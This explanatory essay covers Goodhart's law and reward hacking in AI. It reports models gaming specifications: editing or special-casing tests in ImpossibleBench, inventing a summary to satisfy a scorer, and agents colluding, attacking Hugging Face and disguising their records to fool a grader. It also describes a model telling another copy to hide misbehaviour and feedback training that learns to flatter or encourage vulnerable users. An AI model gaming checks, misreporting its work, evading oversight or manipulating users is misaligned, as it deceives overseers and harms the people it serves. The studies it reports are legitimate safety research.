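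That reassurance depends on how the trial's errors are distributed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than under the bell curve. Suppose the errors follow the Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed, while the true benefits stay as before. A programme that scores 4 now has an expected benefit of about 0.56, but one that scores 40 has an expected benefit of only about 0.05. Beyond a certain point, a higher score suggests a measurement error, and a score of 40 almost certainly comes from a huge one, perhaps a misplaced decimal point.

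Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied what this means for language models trained on human feedback in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Developers commonly penalise such a model for moving too far from the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to each possible answer. Developers hope the penalty keeps the model away from the worst errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues showed that when the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach any level of true value. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty, while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warned that future sources of reward might not, since heavy tails are common in real-world data.

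### Goodhart's law with something left out

A proxy can also fail without any noise. Suppose the town's nurses have 10 hours to divide between the depression clinic ($x_1$ hours) and the children's ward ($x_2$ hours). The true value is $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}$, so the first hour in either place does more good than the tenth. The proxy counts only the clinic.

| Hours at the clinic, $x_1$ | Hours on the ward, $x_2$ | Proxy, $\sqrt{x_1}$ | True value, $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}$ |
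|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true value rises at first and then falls. If the town tests the AI only as far as the equal split, it sees both numbers improve and may conclude that the proxy is safe. With nine hours at the clinic and one on the ward, the true value is back at 4.00, and moving the last hour leaves the town worse off than at the start. The proxy measures the clinic's benefit perfectly throughout. By the test question above, the neglect of the ward is a side effect, which has grown to outweigh that benefit.

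In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result. As before, the proxy omits some of the features people care about, and resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can increase one feature only by reducing another. More of each feature is better, and each has a lowest possible level. The proxy's definition stays fixed, and its value rises with each feature it covers. The system keeps optimizing until the proxy is as high as it can make it. Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state under these conditions, every omitted feature ends at its lowest level, as the ward ends with no nurses. If an omitted feature were above that level, the system could reduce it a little more and use the resources to raise the proxy further, so it would not have finished.

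The lowest level may be tolerable. In the example it is zero hours, and the true value never falls below 3.16. The second theorem gives the conditions under which true value eventually falls below any given level. At least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every number $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ is compact.) Diminishing returns combined with limited resources are a typical reason the second condition holds.

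Two of the assumptions often fail in practice, since people do change specifications and stop machines. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined what happens when people can do both. In the worst case, a system might ruin an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the system doesn't waste resources, people can guarantee some improvement by choosing a proxy that covers the features where extra resources currently do most good, and updating it as the situation changes. In the example, a manager who reviewed the rota after every hour moved would stop at the equal split. The guarantee holds only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, which is close to the condition Wiener attached to his warning in 1960.

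### How good a proxy has to be

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe however an optimiser uses it. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected total rewards under each function. Moving from one policy to the other then improves the proxy and reduces the true reward.

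Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 0, although the attic is worth 1 to the owner and the other two rooms together are worth 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, at least as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone.

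This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic has an expected proxy reward of 1 and an expected true reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic nine times out of ten, has an expected proxy reward of 0.9 and an expected true reward of 1.9. The proxy now ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that something similar happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If all policies are available, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. The same is true if only policies that come close to the best score are available. But if the system is limited to a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor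 a perfect copy of the true ranking. That gives a mathematical reason to limit what a system can do, as the town could by letting its AI assign only appointment slots.

In the theorem, "hackable" means only that a proxy could lead an optimiser astray. The optimiser may never come across the two policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. Some reversals also hardly matter. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot whose reward gives no credit for solving climate change, which the robot is very unlikely to do while learning to wash dishes. They also cite an experiment in which Alexander Pan and colleagues built imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings. Optimising those rewards led to reward hacking in five of them.

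*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises this definition as too restrictive and proposes another. The proxy must first be reasonable, meaning that it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before further training. Reward hacking then occurs if optimising the proxy gives less true reward than the reference policy did, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes as $J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. With the nurses' first rota as the reference, an AI that moved all ten hours to the clinic would be hacking, since 3.16 is less than 4.00. One that stopped at eight hours would not, even though it went past the best split. This definition is closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking, but it depends on the choice of reference policy. If that policy is terrible, a system can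 give up a good deal of true reward without counting as hacking.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Testing whether real language models follow the same curve as the nurses' rota is expensive, because it requires fresh human judgements at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by using a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of the humans. They treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used its preferences between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against those proxies.

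They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, leaves the language model unchanged, generates $n$ answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold reward for best-of-$n$ closely followed

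$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero, the original model's level, at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the formula was $R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Gao and colleagues had chosen the best-of-$n$ formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then checked it at up to 60,000, so it passed a genuine test of prediction.

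Larger proxy models and more training data both gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model's gold reward peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's, so it did not overoptimise sooner. This counts against the idea that more capable systems always exploit a proxy faster, but the comparison covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues cautioned that none of their models was powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. A KL penalty worked much like stopping training early and gave no better gold reward at a given distance.

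They attributed the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, since ordinary noise cannot produce a fall. As training continues, the answers become less like those the proxy was trained on, and its scores become less reliable.

Later work has changed parts of this picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, report that the rise and fall also appears in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and that combining several reward models can reduce it. Their own question was how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of data, which the 2022 experiments had left without a clear formula. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

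$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond about $K = \log M$, permitting more divergence brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. More data raises the limit very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40 per cent.

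Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula fitted the peak far better than steady growth with $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ did. For the smallest proxy it was barely distinguishable from plain $\log M$, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Their theory explains why gold reward would level off better than why it would fall, because extra optimisation of the ideal proxy in their proof is wasted but harmless. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a similar model and, as Aouad and colleagues summarise it, concludes that an agent optimising an objective over a large enough space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability.

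Both sets of experiments used a model in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues therefore measured how a proxy departs from the judgements it learned from, but not how those judgements can depart from what people want, and they called this omission their main limitation. In an earlier experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, people judged from a camera's picture whether a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding it. A proxy that reproduced those people's judgements perfectly would have rewarded this behaviour too.

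## Would a capable AI not know what we meant?

The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera had no concept of a grasp, so it could not have known that it was cheating. An AI able to sedate a whole town would be a different kind of system. It would have to know how much sedative to put in the water, which officials might notice and what they would do about it. With that much knowledge of people, it would surely also know that they don't want to be sedated. This objection to the depression example has three steps:

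1. An AI that can carry out an elaborate literal route must understand people well.
2. An AI that understands people well will see that they don't want that route.
3. An AI that sees this will not take the route.

The objection does not apply when an AI can satisfy its goal literally by simple means. The boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon without understanding anything about racing, and office software could overwrite a column of patient records with as little understanding. But to deceive people by keeping the sedation secret, an AI would have to understand them well enough to predict that they would stop it if they knew. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether an AI that knows a plan is unwanted will refrain from it.

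### The Maverick Nanny

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that such scenarios are incoherent. His title refers to the psychologist Gary Marcus's example of a computer that is programmed to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore pointed out that the machine is supposed to be too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet to believe that benevolence might mean forcing people to do something violently against their will. If a person proposed rewiring everyone's brain to make them happy, most of us would question that person's sanity, and he found it odd to call a machine that made the same proposal superintelligent.

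Loosemore traced the mistake to what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. An intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its information may be out of date and that it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers told it that a design error had led it to the dopamine plan, it would have every reason to believe them. The scenario works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. He thought no coherent system could know it was fallible and still treat its conclusions as final, and he expected a machine built that way to redesign itself.

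This is a good argument about beliefs. If the town's AI expects a certain dose to be harmless and a pharmacist disagrees, the AI should listen, because its estimate may be wrong. But a goal is not an estimate. The AI could accept that the town was wrong to tell it to minimise high scores and still go on minimising them, unless it also aimed to correct such mistakes.

Loosemore did suggest a way to supply that aim. A separate part of the program, the "checking code", would compare each plan with what the programmers said they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had called this an extremely good idea but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to check with people before acting would rewire them before asking. He had a point, because "ask first" is a rule about the order of events and gives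 the machine no quantity to maximise. But the machine could still describe its plan in whatever words were most likely to win approval. The protection also depends on someone designing the check into the machine, not on its intelligence alone.

He also expected safer behaviour from a machine in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints at once, because no single statement of the goal could then ruin everything. He counted about seven billion people as working examples of this design, but found no working examples of a general intelligence built on rigid logic. Today's language models are neural networks, so they are closer to his preferred design than to the logical machines he criticised. If he was right, these models should take context into account instead of following one instruction to an absurd end.

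### Thinking about means and thinking about goals

Müller and Cannon (2021) make a more philosophical version of the objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They examine an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise involves general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, because an AI would need that to escape human control. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal.

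They illustrate the difference with a machine that plays the board game Go. Existing Go programs play far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they consider only moves on the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to look beyond the board and notice, for example, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of such thoughts would be unable to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same.

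Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a capable AI could reflect on its goals but doubts that reflection would change much. Suppose an AI has the goal of making paperclips and wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would judge "better" by the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changed its goal, changing it would lead to more paperclips.

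Häggström also separates the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "fewer wins at Go" to the Go machine, it will reject the claim that killing everyone is bad when the number of wins stays the same. The claim would restrain the machine only if moral truths existed independently of anyone's goals, a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström is sceptical of the combination but does not rule it out, and he admits that his reply is partly circular because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal.

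The reply is therefore that the first two steps of the objection are right but the third is wrong, because understanding a wish does not by itself provide a motive to honour it. A student who copies homework answers, for example, knows what the teacher wanted.

The difference can be put into numbers. Suppose the town's AI chooses the plan $p$ with the lowest value of

$$n(p) + w\,q(p),$$

where $n(p)$ is the number of high scores left, $q(p)$ is the AI's estimate of the probability that the townspeople would object, and $w$ is the weight it gives to their objection. Sedation leaves 0 high scores and has a 0.99 probability of an objection. Treatment leaves 50 and has a probability of 0.02. If $w$ is 0, sedation scores 0 and treatment scores 50, so the AI sedates the town while knowing that people would hate it. If $w$ is 100, sedation scores 99 and treatment 52, so it chooses treatment. If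 $w$ is 20, the AI cares somewhat about objections but still chooses sedation, by 19.8 to 50.4. More intelligence would improve the estimate $q$ without changing $w$.

An AI that never questions $w$ may lack general intelligence, as Müller and Cannon would say, but it could still do harm. They conclude that a highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people design or use it badly.

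### Language models and the spirit of a request

The case for the objection is stronger now than when these papers were written. Developers of language models do try to supply the motive, since the people whose comparisons shape the reward generally prefer the answer that does what the user meant. Someone who asks a chatbot how a town could eradicate depression will normally get an answer about therapists, medication and loneliness without having to forbid sedation. In the formula, training has set $w$ well above 0, and a model that has learned to give weight to what the user meant excludes many bad plans at once.

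Ordinary requests are an easy test, though, because satisfying them honestly usually also earns the best score. To find out how much weight a model gives to the user's wishes, researchers need tasks in which honest work scores badly.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) built such tasks from two existing collections of programming problems, one of short, self-contained exercises and the other of repairs to real software spread over many files. Unit tests check code by comparing its output with the expected output. The researchers changed some of these tests to contradict the written description of the task. In one exercise, the correct answer for a certain input was 2, but the altered test required 3. The researchers told the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. A model could pass only by disregarding the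 description, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the repairs in which one expected value was wrong, but on only 2.9 per cent of the short exercises with the same kind of error. Models sometimes edited the tests despite the instruction. At other times they redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded, or wrote code that detected the test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. The last method suggests that the model had identified both the correct answer and the one that would pass.

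Changing the conditions made a large difference. The next table gives GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks that contained two contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | Short exercises | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | Repairs | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and call for a person, added to strict instructions | Repairs | 54% | 9% |

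The loosest instructions told the model to "pass all tests", which may partly explain the cheating. But GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, both still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time under wording without that phrase. The strict wording lowered o3's rate only to 33 per cent. Giving the models an option to call for a person reduced cheating by both on the repairs, but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

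The fall in GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 per cent is the best evidence here for the objection, since the model nearly always respected the user's wishes once the user spelled them out. But a model that followed the spirit of a request would have needed less spelling out, and on the repairs GPT-5 still cheated more than half the time, even with the strict wording. Zhong and colleagues also found that more capable models generally cheated more on the repairs, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

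### Cheating outside programming

Programming tests cover only a small part of what people ask AI to do. Earlier studies of specification gaming in other tasks often relied on a single toy setting, such as the chess game in Bondarenko et al. (2025). *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) therefore tested leading models in eight settings, five of which involved no programming.

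In one setting, the model worked in customer service and had to send every customer a link to rate the conversation. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, it sorted a user's email and could hide a message recommending a better email assistant. In a sales job, a model could meet its quota only by recording invalid sales. In a data-entry task, one of the instruction files was empty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed this, read the program that would score its work, saw that the scoring checked only the format, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

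Every leading model tested gamed its specification at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. All of these models understand ordinary requests well, so differences in understanding probably don't explain much of this variation. Developers' choices about training may explain more.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested whether models cheat less when they write out longer reasoning before answering. If cheating were thoughtless, they should, because they would have more time to notice that the user wouldn't approve. All six models cheated more at the high reasoning level than at the low one, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The effect also varied between test settings, and the two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning at all. Longer reasoning did not reliably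 reduce cheating, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system will refrain once it has worked out what people want.

Some of the motive to cheat seems to come from training. The researchers compared four models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for reasoning their way to correct answers. All four cheated more often afterwards, with increases of between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent in the others. Part of the increase reflects ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. The comparison also can't show whether training had rewarded cheating or only a persistent style of reasoning. There is more direct evidence for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic attributed the model's habit of writing code to fit particular tests at least partly to training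 that had rewarded the same behaviour.

Rewarding such habits may have wider effects. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, on cheating in the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use for their products, and a related paper. They take these as evidence that models that learn to exploit a reward can also become more likely to sabotage code or human oversight, and to pretend during training to have goals they don't have. If so, a badly chosen reward can make a model less likely to act in its users' interests, even in tasks very different from the one where it learned to cheat.

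Explicitly banning the relevant trick reduced cheating in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had cheated little to begin with. In the sales task, cheating fell to nearly zero. But the researchers knew which trick to ban because they had designed the opportunity. Outside an experiment, users would face the same difficulty the town had when it forbade one route at a time.

### A test that cheating made unreadable

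The models in these two studies are no longer the newest, but there is no sign that the problem has disappeared. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were meant to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task disallowed, and detected it at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

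Normally, METR treats a cheating attempt as a failure. With GPT-5.6 Sol, that decision determined the result.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) pointed out that the highest figure amounts to nearly seven full-time working weeks. The estimates are so unstable partly because the collection has very few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, so a few attempts can change the result substantially. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its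 competitors.

METR warned that the wording of its tasks could have affected the cheating rate, so the rate may partly reflect unclear rules. Concealment is harder to explain by unclear rules. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A system has a reason to hide something if it expects people to object, so these attempts suggest that the model had some grasp of what people wanted.

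METR found it partly reassuring that much of the misconduct was done openly, because if OpenAI could detect cheating this easily, it would probably also detect something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR would worry more if a later model appeared much better behaved, because it might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

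### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, cheating on a test led to an attack on a real company. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a "flag", data proving they had succeeded. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness could not be used to break in.

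OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which METR staff and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research examined the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

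The agents were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours, they had a way to produce a correct flag for any task without breaking into the software. But their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they looked for ways to replace the target with an easier one, alter their own records or interfere with the scoring. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work and seemed mainly intended to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the flags they already had would have been enough.

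This is stronger evidence against the objection's third step than the programming tests are. The agents had correctly inferred that the test's designers wanted them to use the intended weakness, and that knowledge helped them plan a more elaborate deception to make it look as if they had. METR also found agents that recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. In line with the objection, though, at least one agent called the activity malicious and declined to take part.

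There is little doubt that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, but any summary of their motives is less certain. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Some of the communication was missing from their data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. About 7 per cent of the records they evaluated contained actions that the agents had successfully disguised, though only on a small scale.

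The incident was more serious than a false entry in a spreadsheet, and one of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". But the agents' task was already to break into software, so attacking another computer system was a shorter step for them than for an assistant in a clinic. They were also trying to pass a test, and nothing METR reported suggests that they were pursuing a lasting plan for the world outside it.

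### An impossible target at the clinic

Like the tasks that produced the most cheating, the town's instruction sets a target that can't be reached honestly. "Eradicate depression" requires 0 high scores, and the best treatment available leaves 50. An AI that takes the target seriously and can edit the patient records is in a similar position to Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the empty file.

These studies therefore make the falsification plan quite credible. Current systems sometimes satisfy a specification in ways that they recognise as unwanted in their own reasoning, in both office tasks and programming. The studies don't show how often this would happen in a real clinic, because the researchers chose situations in which honest work would score badly. A town that asked its AI for the best result it could achieve, and for a report on the patients it could not help, would remove much of the pressure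 to cheat. Giving GPT-5 the option to call for a person worked in a similar way, cutting its cheating on the repairs from 54 to 9 per cent.

These studies don't show that an AI would carry out the killing plan. None of the systems physically harmed anyone to improve its score, and a model that invents a summary may still refuse to poison a reservoir. Training could lead a model to give little weight to a user's wish for honest code and enormous weight to human life. But the evidence shows that a developer has to instill the weight on human life and check that it holds, because a model's understanding of what people want doesn't guarantee either.

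## User approval as a stand-in for wellbeing

Many people already turn to AI for help with their mental health. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 24 and 48.7 per cent of users had turned to language models for this. Some people use apps built for therapy, and others use general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The company behind the chatbot rarely learns whether a user recovered, but it does learn whether she pressed the thumbs-up button and whether she came back the next day. These signals are tempting proxies for how much the chatbot helps because they cost almost nothing to collect.

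### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

Paid raters usually compare two answers to the same question, but an ordinary user sees and rates only one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that works with such single ratings. The developer sorts conversations with the current model by whether they got a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, then trains the model to favour replies like the approved ones over replies like the others. The developer then collects ratings of the new version and repeats the process. If users slightly prefer replies that agree with them, each round can make the model a little more agreeable.

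Continued use can also serve as a reward, with a return visit in place of the thumbs-up. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychologist Alison Darcy, who founded the therapy-chatbot company Woebot Health, contrasts therapy bots with companion apps, which companies often optimise for retention, engagement or income. Retention is an odd measure of treatment, because a patient who recovers may stop using the chatbot, while one who stays depressed and talks to it every night counts as a success.

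Thumbs-up ratings are a less obviously flawed measure of recovery. Suppose a depressed man tells a chatbot that he wants to cancel dinner with his sister. He'll probably prefer a reply saying he deserves a quiet evening to one suggesting he go for an hour. He rates the reply at once, but the harm from repeatedly cancelling plans appears weeks later, and no rating records it. Williams and colleagues call this myopia. They add that people like to have their views confirmed, and that users can't see everything a chatbot does on their behalf.

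### Two users in a hundred

To test how far such training could go, Williams and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users, because repeatedly releasing a possibly harmful chatbot to real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful. In the therapy setting, a simulated user described a temptation, such as drug use or theft, and rated a single reply. At first, the researchers made every user approve of replies that encouraged them to give in. Almost all the model's replies were harmless before this training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use, theft and violence.

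Many real people in therapy would rate a difficult truth above encouragement, so the researchers then made most of the users disapprove of harmful replies. Even when only 2 per cent of users approved of such replies, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Training favours this behaviour because it earns more approval. If 98 of 100 users approve only of good advice and 2 approve only of encouragement, a model that gives everyone good advice earns 98 approvals, while a model that gives each user the reply they prefer earns 100.

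| What the model does | Thumbs-up from the 98 | Thumbs-up from the 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Encourages everyone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives the 98 good advice and encourages the 2 | 98 | 2 | 100 |

Only the last policy earns the highest possible score. It is also hard to detect, because a random sample of conversations will mostly contain good advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with such users as 2 per cent of the total.

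Two obvious fixes worked only partly. Williams and colleagues first added ordinary safety examples to the training data, making up as much as 75 per cent of it. The model's scores on standard tests improved, but its harmful behaviour in the therapy setting barely fell. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a setting where the chatbot booked tickets, it replaced one deception, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, with another, trying to talk customers out of travelling.

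The simulation assumed that some users would approve of harmful replies, so it shows how training responds to such users, not how common they are. Research described in *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* provides some evidence from real people, who preferred and trusted flattering replies but became surer of their own beliefs and less willing to repair conflicts with others. Such people would give a thumbs-up to replies that made their relationships worse.

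### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on users' approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company linked this behaviour to the risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the primary reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

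Giving users' ratings more weight can make a flattering reply score higher than a frank one, even if nobody has decided that flattery is good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward scores the frank reply 2 points higher and the users' ratings score the flattering reply 3 points higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.9 and the ratings 0.1, the frank reply leads by $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.5$. With equal weights of 0.5, the flattering reply leads by 0.5.

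Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those that could have delayed a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests track thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they were unlikely to expose a model that had become too good at winning approval. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

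The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o (2025)*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. OpenAI still regards users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky. Using only the thumbs-down ratings wouldn't remove the problem, because users can also reject a reply for being frank.

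The episode is weaker evidence about ratings than the simulation in one respect, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not isolate the effect of each. But it involved real users of a widely used product, and the model's behavior changed in the direction the simulation would predict.

### Trials that lowered depression scores

Chatbots can also help people who are depressed. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. They measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, with higher scores for worse symptoms.

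After four weeks, the average score had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waiting list, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal of the trial. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22. Researchers usually treat a fall of 5 points as meaningful for a patient. The Therabot group passed that mark, but people on the waiting list also improved, so the chatbot accounts for only about 3.5 points of the fall at four weeks. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 users of another chatbot without a comparison group, so their study can't separate the chatbot's effect from improvement that would have happened anyway. Two of them worked for the company that makes the chatbot they studied.

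Therabot's developers trained it on dialogues selected by experts, and staff reviewed its replies after it sent them, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial therefore supports a closely supervised chatbot built around established therapy, but it didn't test what happens when a chatbot is trained to win approval. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants trusted Therabot about as much as they would a mental health professional. Approval and improvement went together in this trial, but that correlation can disappear once training rewards approval itself.

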